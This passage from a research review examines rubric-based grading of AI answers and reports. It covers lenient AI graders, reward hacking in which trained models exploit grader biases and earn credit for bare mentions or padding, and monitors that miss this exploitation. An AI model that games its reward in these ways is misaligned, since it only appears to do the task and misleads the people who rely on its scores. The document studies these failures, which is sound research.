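Besides their wording, the science rubrics differ in having about 7.5 criteria per question and some negative weights, while the other domains have 27 to 32 positive criteria. A name inserted into a science answer therefore has fewer criteria it could meet, even by luck. The paper acknowledges that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's shape. The result supports writing criteria that demand a derivation, but testing that advice would require changing the wording while keeping the subject and the number of criteria the same.

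The 32% for medicine compares naming an item with adding other substantive material, which could have met several criteria at once. It therefore doesn't show how naming an item compares with analysing that same item. It also ignores length, and a mention less than a third as long as the added material would earn more per word. Under the medical rubrics, bare mentions earned some credit, but added substance earned more per edit.

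A separate check suggests that naming items did not improve the answers. Another AI grader judged whether each answer included only helpful material and avoided repetition. When the researchers added a bare mention of an item, the rubric score rose, but the share of medical answers passing this check fell by 17 points. Adding substance lowered that share by 25 points, so the grader penalized added material in general, not just empty mentions.

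It is unclear how far these results carry over to research reports. The model, Qwen3-4B, was small and wrote short answers, averaging about 3,000 characters on HealthBench, and a single grader supplied the rewards. Its answers also left most of the HealthBench criteria unmet, so there was a lot of room for an inserted name to raise the score. A strong research agent that writes 7,500 words has probably named most of the relevant items already, so one more name would earn less. Deleting a key sentence might also lower the score even less than it did here, since long reports tend to repeat their main points.

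### Insertion and deletion tests beyond short answers

Search engine researchers have tested similar insertions. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that AI graders labelled more random or irrelevant passages as relevant when the words of a search query were added to them. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that adding query words generally had a low or negligible effect on two AI graders, but that inserting whole sentences misled them badly. Judging whether a passage matches a query, as the graders did in these tests, is simpler than judging whether a report deals with a risk. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested grading with rubrics and found that AI graders became less accurate after another model had superficially edited the weaker answers to suit the criteria.

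The closest test on reports comes from a method that grades them by key facts, called nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces the method to a 2003 question-answering competition and defines a nugget as a fact that an assessor can judge as present or absent in a response. In the audit's terms, a nugget is a specific assertion. Some versions allow more than a yes or no verdict. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes one that labels each nugget as vital or merely good to have, and lets the grader mark it as partially supported. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes another, in which a model rates from 0 to 5 how effectively a report addresses the nugget.

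In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much a report-writing system can gain by knowing the nuggets in advance. Their system, Crucible, starts from a list of questions, extracts sentences that answer them from documents, and assembles those sentences into a report with citations. The test used 19 report requests, and human assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget was the sum that a court ordered its maker, Bayer, to pay a particular plaintiff.

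When Crucible used the assessors' own questions instead of its predictions of them, the share of nuggets it covered rose by 44% to 59%. After the researchers also removed sentences that failed the grader's own checks, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures, including citation support. Its method selects one or more sentences per question and has no step for weighing facts against each other or drawing a conclusion. A list of cited facts was therefore enough for a nearly perfect score, although a bare mention would not have been, because "Bayer faces several lawsuits" does not give the sum.

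Two of the four measures discourage analysis. One divides the number of nuggets covered by the number of sentences, and the other is the share of sentences that contain a nugget. In a bridge report graded with these measures, the divers' measurements would count as nuggets. A sentence explaining that a new bridge would come too late would lower both scores unless an assessor had listed that conclusion as a nugget.

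The team also compared two reports on the Roundup request, one from the basic system and one from the system with full inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. Some valued the range of figures in the basic report, while one member found the citations in the other more trustworthy. This is a single pair of reports, and the same language model both wrote and graded the reports in the main experiment. Still, Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements.

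*RubricAtlas* (2026) reverses the test by deleting passages from research reports. Its graders must cite the passage that justifies each yes and may not fill gaps from their own knowledge. After the deletion, the score on the targeted question fell in 20 of 27 cases with one grader and in 22 with another. This is a better result than in the clinical experiment, where removing the key advice hardly changed the score, but that experiment measured the total score rather than a single question. In the remaining five to seven cases, the score did not fall. The report may have made the same point elsewhere, or the grader's scoring may have varied, as it did when it graded unchanged reports again.

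## Do AI graders enforce a criterion that asks for more than a mention?

Suppose the council replaces "the report discusses risks" with "the report names the most serious risk and explains what it means for the recommendation". The general passage about budgets, closures and the river should fail, because it doesn't single out any risk and wouldn't change any recommendation. But the new wording helps only if the grader applies it. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, two small graders still passed about 70% and 82% of criteria after an edit removed the content that met them.

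Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of error in graders that were being used to train a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on medical and science questions, with a single grader supplying the reward in each run. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grader's verdicts but had no influence on training. They received the same answers, criteria and instructions as the grader, so any difference in verdicts comes from the graders and not from the rubric.

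### How often weak and strong graders pass too much

Before training, the researchers compared possible graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of the three checkers on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions in each field. The percentages below are shares of all verdicts.

| Grader | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly failed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, science |
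|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The untrained model's answers failed most criteria, so graders had more chances to pass a criterion wrongly than to fail one wrongly, which helps make all of these graders look lenient. The untrained model earned about 29% of the weight in the medical rubrics. If its answers also met about 29% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15% of the criteria they failed and wrongly failed about 23% of those they met, which would make it unreliable in medicine rather than lenient. An unreliable grader can still do harm in training, because the model is rewarded for each wrong pass.

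For the training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one. Every 25 training steps they tested the model on the same 300 questions per field, which it had not trained on, and calculated an exploitation rate. This is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i\, n_i}$$

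The weights $w_i$ are as before. Here $n_i$ is 1 if the grader passes criterion $i$ now but failed it at the previous test, and $r_i$ is 1 if all three checkers fail it now. Suppose the grader newly passes three criteria in the bridge report, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three checkers fail the 5-point criterion, and two of them fail the 3-point one. The rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%, because a criterion counts against the grader only if all three checkers fail it.

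With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

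The 65% rate counts only what the grader has newly credited since the previous test, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's score is undeserved. The rate can also rise because the model has run out of real improvements. That happened to some extent here, as the score from the checkers in the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then levelled off. But the paper also reports that training produced more wrong credits, so a lack of correct ones doesn't fully explain the higher rate.

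### Six ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training grader gave credit by mistake. A smaller model sorted these sentences into six types. In the table, the bridge criteria and passages are invented, and the two smallest shares come from subtracting the published figures.

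| Type of failure | Share | What the criterion requires | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of a two-part demand | 32.9% | Names the most serious risk and explains what it means for the recommendation | "The most serious risk is flood damage to the middle pier." |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States how much of the pier's foundation is exposed | "The pier's foundation needs regular inspection." |
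| The grader infers the claim | 17.9% | States that a new bridge would come too late to protect the pier | The report gives the dates 2031 and 2032 in different sections and does not compare them. |
| The required reason or contrast is missing | 16.6% | Recommends laying rock around the pier, with the reason for doing it next summer | "The council should lay rock around the pier next summer." |
| A related concept replaces the right one | about 8% | Gives the safe limit for exposed foundation | The report gives the weight limit for lorries. |
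| Too few items | about 3% | Compares at least three alternatives | The report compares two. |

The largest type of wrong credit matters most for the council's new criterion, because that criterion has two parts. A report can meet the easy part by naming a risk and still leave the reader to work out the consequence. The graders' instructions required a verdict of false if any part of a criterion was not met. Nearly a third of the wrong credits broke that rule.

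The result is similar when a required reason is missing, but the report may look more finished because it contains a recommendation, and a grader that looks for the recommendation will find it. A grader that accepts a sentence because its topic matches is checking only for a mention, even though the criterion asks for more. For example, "The pier's foundation needs regular inspection" is about the right part of the bridge, but it would be true of almost any bridge over a river.

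Together, these three types account for 70.6% of the wrong credits, but not all of those are bare mentions in the strict sense. An answer can analyse one part of a demand thoroughly and omit the other. About half of the weight in these rubrics is for specific assertions, so many of the missing parts are probably medical or scientific facts rather than analysis. But inferred claims can hide missing analysis too. In the example with the two dates, the grader does the reasoning that the report should have done and then credits the report for it.

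GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. The criteria may also be part of the explanation, because if many of them have two parts, any careless grader will often give full credit when only one part is met. Either way, a stronger grader lets fewer bare mentions through, but those that remain are likely to take the same forms.

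### How much a stricter grader can settle

In a second comparison, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used HealthBench criteria written by physicians to compare two graders, Doubao-lite and the stricter DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the study's training grader. On the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of about 8,000 criteria passed with Doubao-lite but failed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, that share rose to between 44% and 46% in three separate runs. The researchers had told the training grader to be strict and to pass a criterion only if the answer met all its requirements.

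Some of these disagreements concern clarity rather than missing content. Some of the physicians' criteria require the answer to state an emergency referral clearly, and the trained model wrote much longer answers. An answer that buries the referral under two thousand characters of other advice still contains it, so a lenient grader has some reason to pass it.

The stricter grader is also not always right. On nearly the same sets of questions, the untrained model's answers scored 78.0 with Doubao-lite, 54.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 with GPT-5.6-luna. Comparing the graders with physicians helps only a little in deciding which score is right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average physician reached only 0.65. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is simply too strict, that could explain why the graders disagreed before training, but not why they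 disagreed so much more afterwards, unless the longer answers were harder to grade.

The same caution applies to the three checkers in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field and measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The checkers scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the model they were checking, scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the checkers rejected may therefore have been correct.

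GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only 3 to 7 points below the checkers, yet its exploitation rates were several times those of GPT-OSS-120B. The accuracy test used ordinary answers from older models, which experts had graded, whereas the exploitation rates come from answers by a model that was being trained on its grader's scores. A grader can therefore do almost as well as others in an accuracy test and much worse when its scores are used as the training reward. The size of that difference is uncertain because the researchers had the computing budget for only one training run per setting.

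### What planted biases suggest about shallow text

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known bias into the grading, because with an ordinary grader researchers can't be sure which bias a model is exploiting. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 points to an answer's normal rubric score if a second grader detects a chosen feature. The features are particular words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health.

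In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its score with the bonus kept rising while its score without it stalled or fell. The model began exploiting the reassuring tone in health answers at around step 68 and particular words by about step 116, but self-praise only after step 450. Before the exploitation began, self-praise was less common in answers that did the task well, while the tone and the particular words were about equally common in good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it tends to accompany good work. Once the model had found a bias, it used the rewarded feature more and more, though the fixed format spread slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

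None of the planted biases favoured bare mentions. But naming risks usually accompanies good work, since a report has to name a risk to analyse it, and even a small model can easily write "this project carries risks". If the pattern holds, a model would discover early that a grader rewards bare mentions and would exploit this quickly. That prediction is based on six runs with one small model, and repeating the experiment with a bonus for bare mentions would test it.

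CHERRL also shows why such a habit is easy to miss. A monitor that examined samples from separate training steps raised no alert in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early and late answers detected all six, with an average error of 20 steps. A generic sentence about risks looks harmless by itself, and a reader would notice the habit only after seeing that the sentence had replaced something more specific.

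### Tests of newer graders on research reports

GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the training experiment, is an old model, and newer ones do much better on clearly worded criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 criteria for research reports. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. The labelling rules come close to banning bare mentions, because a report fails if it discusses a related topic but omits a comparison, number, step or conclusion that the criterion requires.

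The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, slightly above the human average of 94.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that a grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Eight other models scored above 90%. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on criteria about format but only 86.4% on criteria about reasoning, which are closer to what the council wants to check.

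Peng and colleagues also read the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. The grader either treated partial evidence as fully meeting the criterion or added a requirement that was not in it. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to accept partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter about facts and formatting. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three checkers in the training experiment. If it was equally lenient there, the reported exploitation rates are too low, because a wrong credit isn't counted when even one checker accepts it.

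The high scores may not carry over to the council's new criterion. When building their test, the researchers removed criteria that combine several independent conditions, although some with more than one mandatory part remained. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out many cases in which a grader could make the most common mistake in the training experiment, which was accepting one part of a two-part demand.

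Telling the grader to be stricter did not reliably help. The standard prompt already told it to answer "no" for partial coverage. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass a criterion only if the report covered it explicitly and completely, and tested this with six models on a fifth of the data. On research reports, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.0 points for four models and rose by at most 1.0 point for the other two. A stricter prompt may stop some bare mentions from passing, but it can also lead a grader to reject good analysis that uses different words. Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict helped only modestly, since repeated votes can't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

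Using different graders is more promising, but their errors are not independent. In the same study, the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports. If this is the share of two graders' combined errors that both made, independent graders with similar accuracy would overlap by about 4%.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human labels on 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks, none of which consists of research reports. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers, many of which checked whether something was present, the three models matched the human labels 76% to 79% of the time. They also tested two classifiers that return probabilities instead of written verdicts. When a classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the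 same wrong answer more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. So if a second AI grader also passes the council's general passage, its agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Whether human markers make the same mistake

People also find partial fulfilment hard to judge. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only yes or no, AI graders agreed with human annotators at a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76. When they added a "partially satisfied" verdict, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that fall is expected, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two. But a passage that half-addresses a risk belongs in the middle category, and forcing a yes-or-no verdict hides the disagreement but doesn't settle whether the passage should pass.

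With training and clear definitions, people can apply the middle category, partly satisfied, consistently. Annotators with PhD-level expertise used three labels for *DRBench Pro* and reached a kappa of 0.841 over 3,695 verdicts, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. To compare these labels with AI graders' verdicts on a yes-or-no basis, the researchers counted a partly satisfied criterion as not covered, so a bare mention with the middle label would count as a failure.

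Studies differ on whether people or AI graders are more lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, the AI grader's most common error was passing what human reviewers failed. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, while the grader agreed with one on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), by contrast, AI graders were stricter than the experts who checked rubric items. The graders nearly always agreed when the experts failed an item, but they also failed many items that the experts had passed. The paper suggests that the two groups interpreted partial fulfilment differently. If so, the experts gave full credit for partly met criteria, the same mistake the AI graders made in the training experiment. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that AI graders gave lower ratings than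 people did on six of seven sets of graded criteria, although unstated rating conventions could explain this.

People with experience in the subject also disagree about whether a report meets a criterion. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each judged 4,052 rubric items for reports. On average, two analysts agreed on 81.1% of the items, while an analyst and an AI grader agreed on 84.8%. When the three AI graders disagreed, the analysts also disagreed 60% of the time. Disagreement between AI graders is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the passage, though the answer may not be obvious to them either.

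None of these studies compared how human markers judge a bare mention and a worked-out version of the same passage. People clearly disagree about partial fulfilment, but nobody has measured how often they would pass the council's general passage under the new criterion.

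## Does training against checklists teach models to list?

A lenient grader rewards a model for criteria it has not met. Even with a strict grader, a model can meet more criteria and still write worse answers if the rubric asks mostly for mentions. Two studies trained small models on medical rubrics and compared their answers with those of the untrained models.

### What a model learned from a strong grader

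In the run that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed most closely, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 12,519 medical questions, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, supplied the reward. The model did not see the rubrics. The three checkers then graded the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. The percentages below are shares of the total weight of each type of criterion. The last column divides the gain by the share the untrained model missed.

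| Type of criterion | Untrained | Trained | Change (points) | Part of the missing share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | 47% |
| Topic mention | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | 36% |
| Listing of entities | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | 25% |
| Specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | 16% |
| Style | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | 12% |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | 5% |
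| Constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | none |

A bare mention can usually satisfy the three types with the largest gains. These types make up 29.6% of the weight but account for about half of the total gain of 13.5 points. Specific assertions account for most of the remaining gain because they make up so much of the weight. The model therefore also learned to state more of the required facts, but it improved less at this.

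One possible reason is that some criteria are easier to guess. Many medical rubrics reward advice to see a doctor, while few cover plasma volume in pregnancy. When the researchers put the criteria in the untrained model's prompt, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, so it could already write most of what the rubrics required when told what to include. Training on thousands of rubrics could teach it the items that recur, and those tend to be generic.

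The pattern is weaker on HealthBench, whose criteria the model had not trained on. The model gained 10.8 points there on disclaimers, 10.7 on listings, and 8.6 each on topics and specific assertions.

The researchers also asked the three checkers which model's answer was better. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. In their ratings without the rubric, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7, while conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0. Safety fell slightly, and the overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

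The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably contributed to this result. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable in medicine, but it works against a model whose answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The longer answers did contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how much of the rubric an answer satisfied, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

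The result was also weaker on HealthBench. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons where both ways of judging produced a winner, and they rated it only 0.24 points higher overall. HealthBench rubrics include more penalties, which may explain the weaker result, but the trained model's answers were also shorter there, at about 3,400 characters.

### Higher coverage and worse medical answers

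*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps, using an additive score from the grader Doubao-mini as the reward. The researchers repeated the training three times with different random seeds and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria.

The score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, including penalties, which the paper calls "coverage", rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the other set, 34 criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The larger Qwen3-8B's score on that set fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

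In a repeat of the experiment that saved the model every 50 steps, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. Stopping training halfway would have avoided little of this loss.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for this case. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the emergency referral in text. The second requires it to ask for the missing information that determines whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. In another example, the trained model told the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words.

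The answer in the emergency example gives the right advice but in the wrong place, so it is not a bare mention. The bridge report would have the same fault if it recommended laying rock around the pier only on page nine, after accurate but less urgent material about road closures and wildlife. Neither study counted bare mentions in the trained models' answers, so their results are better evidence that rubric training makes a model include too much than that it makes each passage empty.

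### What the controls rule out

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find out what caused the fall. The table also includes three changes relevant to the dispute over the cause.

| Training run | Physicians' consensus criteria | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive score | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
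| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Small penalty for drifting from the original model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Larger penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole answer | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Additive score with one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

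Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved the score on the consensus criteria. The paper concludes that length is not the cause. But these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test does not show what would happen at that length. The grouped criteria are better evidence, because they improved the score by 8.9 points while the answers remained over 10,000 characters long.

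A drift penalty lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from the original model's. The larger penalty prevented most of the loss, but also most of the gain in coverage. This shows that a model that changes little keeps its strengths, but it doesn't identify which part of the reward is harmful. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either, as described earlier.

The researchers also evaluated the trained model with two other graders. With GPT-5.6-luna, the score on the consensus criteria fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, it fell from 78.0 to 69.8. The loss therefore occurs with graders other than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though its size depends heavily on the grader.

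However, Doubao-mini supplied the reward in all of these training runs, so a lenient training grader could have contributed to the fall. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weak training grader with the strong one, the loss in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A stronger grader might also have reduced the loss in the Doubao-mini runs, but probably would not have removed it.

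Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection raised the score on the consensus criteria to 66.3, so the medical questions and rubrics are not harmful in themselves. But the model had good answers to imitate during fine-tuning, while in rubric training it had to find its own way to earn points. The reward is therefore the most likely cause, though this control doesn't show whether the problem lies in the grader, the criteria or the way the score combines them.

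### Missing criteria or added-up scores?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics cause the problem because they cover what an answer should include much more fully than what it should avoid. If no criterion penalises padding, padding doesn't lower a model's score. In their medical run, the model's score on criteria that reward the presence of something rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of the weight after training, while its score on criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

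*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss to the additive score, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. The grouped run tested this by keeping the wording of the criteria the same but giving the model credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, even though the rubric had the same omissions as before.

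Another run supports equally well the explanation that the rubrics were missing criteria. The researchers kept the additive score but added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping, and coverage did not fall. The result, reported in an appendix, conflicts with the main text's claim that only changes to how criteria are combined made a difference.

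That run should not carry too much weight, because the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' consensus criteria and so partly trains the model for the test. The training grader also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures the grader gave to the untrained model's answers and judged 52% of them unwarranted. According to the paper, the criterion affects length rather than errors. But it does penalize unnecessary material, if crudely, which the original rubrics did not.

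The run with one score for the whole answer fits both explanations. The training grader read all the criteria and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The model therefore could not earn points for each criterion separately, but the grader could also lower the mark for faults that no criterion named.

The two explanations are compatible. Combining the added criterion with rewritten groups of criteria gave a score of 43.1, which is higher than with either change alone but still 11 points below the untrained model. The rewritten groups also differ from the simple ones in other ways, so the figures don't show exactly how much each cause contributes.

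The studies also differ in what they can show about cause. Mahmoud and colleagues trained once per setting and did not vary the rubrics, so they can show that the problem persists with a strong grader but not that missing penalties cause it. They call their evidence correlational and propose adding negative criteria as a next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varied the reward and repeated its main runs three times. It gives causal evidence that the additive score causes some of the harm in medicine, for two small models and one training grader. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while grouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5, so the wording also matters there.

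Researchers have also proposed ways to intervene at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that a model cannot keep optimising for the same list.

### Where rubric training helped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on rubrics for science, general dialogue and writing. Two AI graders compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubrics. Each cell below gives the number of wins out of about 300 comparisons. The rest were ties or had verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

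| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: untrained / trained | GPT-5.6-luna: untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 / 71 | 229 / 16 |
| Science | 3 / 262 | 151 / 15 |
| Dialogue | 45 / 138 | 81 / 99 |
| Writing | 0 / 292 | 4 / 266 |

On writing tasks, both graders overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. Its score on WritingBench, a test that uses separate criteria for each task, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. The writing rubrics also used an additive score and had about as many criteria as the medical ones, so additive rewards do not always make answers worse. The paper does not explain why writing improved. Length may be less of a fault in a requested piece of writing than in an answer to a parent asking about a fever.

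In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained model's more complete answers worth their extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. On ResearchQA's scholarly questions, training raised the share of the rubric that answers covered from 51.8% to 62.9%. But at most 1% of the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed a separate check for including only helpful material and avoiding repetition, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions.

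Human readers of research reports could disagree in the same way. Someone new to bridge engineering may want an overview of everything that can go wrong, while a councillor who has to vote tomorrow needs to know about the pier.

### From medical answers to research reports

Of these tests, the scholarly questions are the closest to a commissioned report, and their evidence against rubric training is more mixed than the evidence from medicine. A report also needs some breadth. The council asked for six elements, so a model that learns to include more of them is partly doing what the council wants. In the fever case, by contrast, most of the added material only delayed the advice the parent needed.

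The small models are another limitation. A frontier agent can often carry out an analysis that Qwen3-4B cannot, so it has less need to replace analysis with easy points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained larger models only with the weak grader, so their runs don't show whether judges without the rubric would still prefer a larger model before training to the same model trained with a strong grader.

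Other features of commissioned reports make listing more likely. The council's criteria only name topics, and a long report has room for many bare mentions, so a reader may not notice how little each one adds. The medical results therefore make it plausible that frontier agents tend to list, but they don't show how strong the tendency is.

### Research agents trained on rubrics

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented example of rubric training for research reports. The researchers fine-tuned an agent with 8 billion parameters, then trained it on rubrics that changed as it learned. A language model wrote the initial criteria using search results. During training, it compared several of the agent's reports on the same question and added criteria for strengths and faults that the existing ones missed. For example, if the agent copied its sources word for word to improve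 its citation score, a new criterion could penalise that.

The method also removes an added criterion when all the sampled reports receive the same score on it. If "the report discusses risks" were an added criterion for the bridge report, the method would remove it once every draft mentioned risks. The language model could then add a criterion about whether the report explains what the exposed foundation means for the timetable, but it might instead add one that only checks for another topic some drafts had missed.

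Rubric training raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All four use rubrics for grading, so the result shows that the agent learned to meet criteria it had not trained on, but not whether readers would find its reports more analytical. Shao and colleagues also tested the agent on 47 questions about genetic diseases. One of their measures, evidence synthesis, checks whether a report contains a statement about how several sources relate to each other, but a fairly superficial sentence could meet that criterion.

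Training with fixed rubrics gave more mixed results in one experiment. After a model trained for 500 steps on criteria written from search results, its score on one literature benchmark rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Its scores on HealthBench and a general research benchmark hardly changed, and its score on ResearchQA fell from 68.6 to 66.9. Training on a fixed checklist therefore did not consistently improve even coverage. In a longer comparison, letting the rubrics change raised the average score by up to 2 points.

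Shao and colleagues also found that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always produce the best benchmark scores. They suspect that the agent may have learned the preferences of its training grader. *Rubric Dropout* monitors for this by having a stronger grader from another model family check the same answers every 20 steps and counting the criteria that only the training grader passes. This can detect wrong passes by the training grader, but not bare mentions that both graders correctly accept because the criterion is weak.

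Other systems base the reward on more than the rubric score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives the rubric half of the total reward and divides the rest between format, citations and use of search tools. None of these directly rewards analysis, so that reward still has to come from the rubric's criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* prompts a model to explain how it would carry out each step of a research plan and why the step is needed. This can encourage analysis, but the reward won't reinforce it if the criteria only cover what the plan contains.

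The most direct report of listing comes from StepFun, which developed a research agent with 32 billion parameters. According to its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), earlier versions of the agent scored 57 on ResearchRubrics, the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, but human evaluators found that they tended towards "fragmented information stacking" instead of deep analysis. StepFun attributes the mismatch to checklist scores, which reward including key points more than connecting them.

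This shows that a research agent can score well on a rubric while human readers find its reports shallow, but it doesn't show that rubric training made them shallow. The report does not compare the depth of the same agent's writing before and after reinforcement learning. It notes that models without training for research tasks often write superficial bullet points and short, loosely connected sentences. Some of the listing may therefore have been there from the start, without the rubric score reflecting it.

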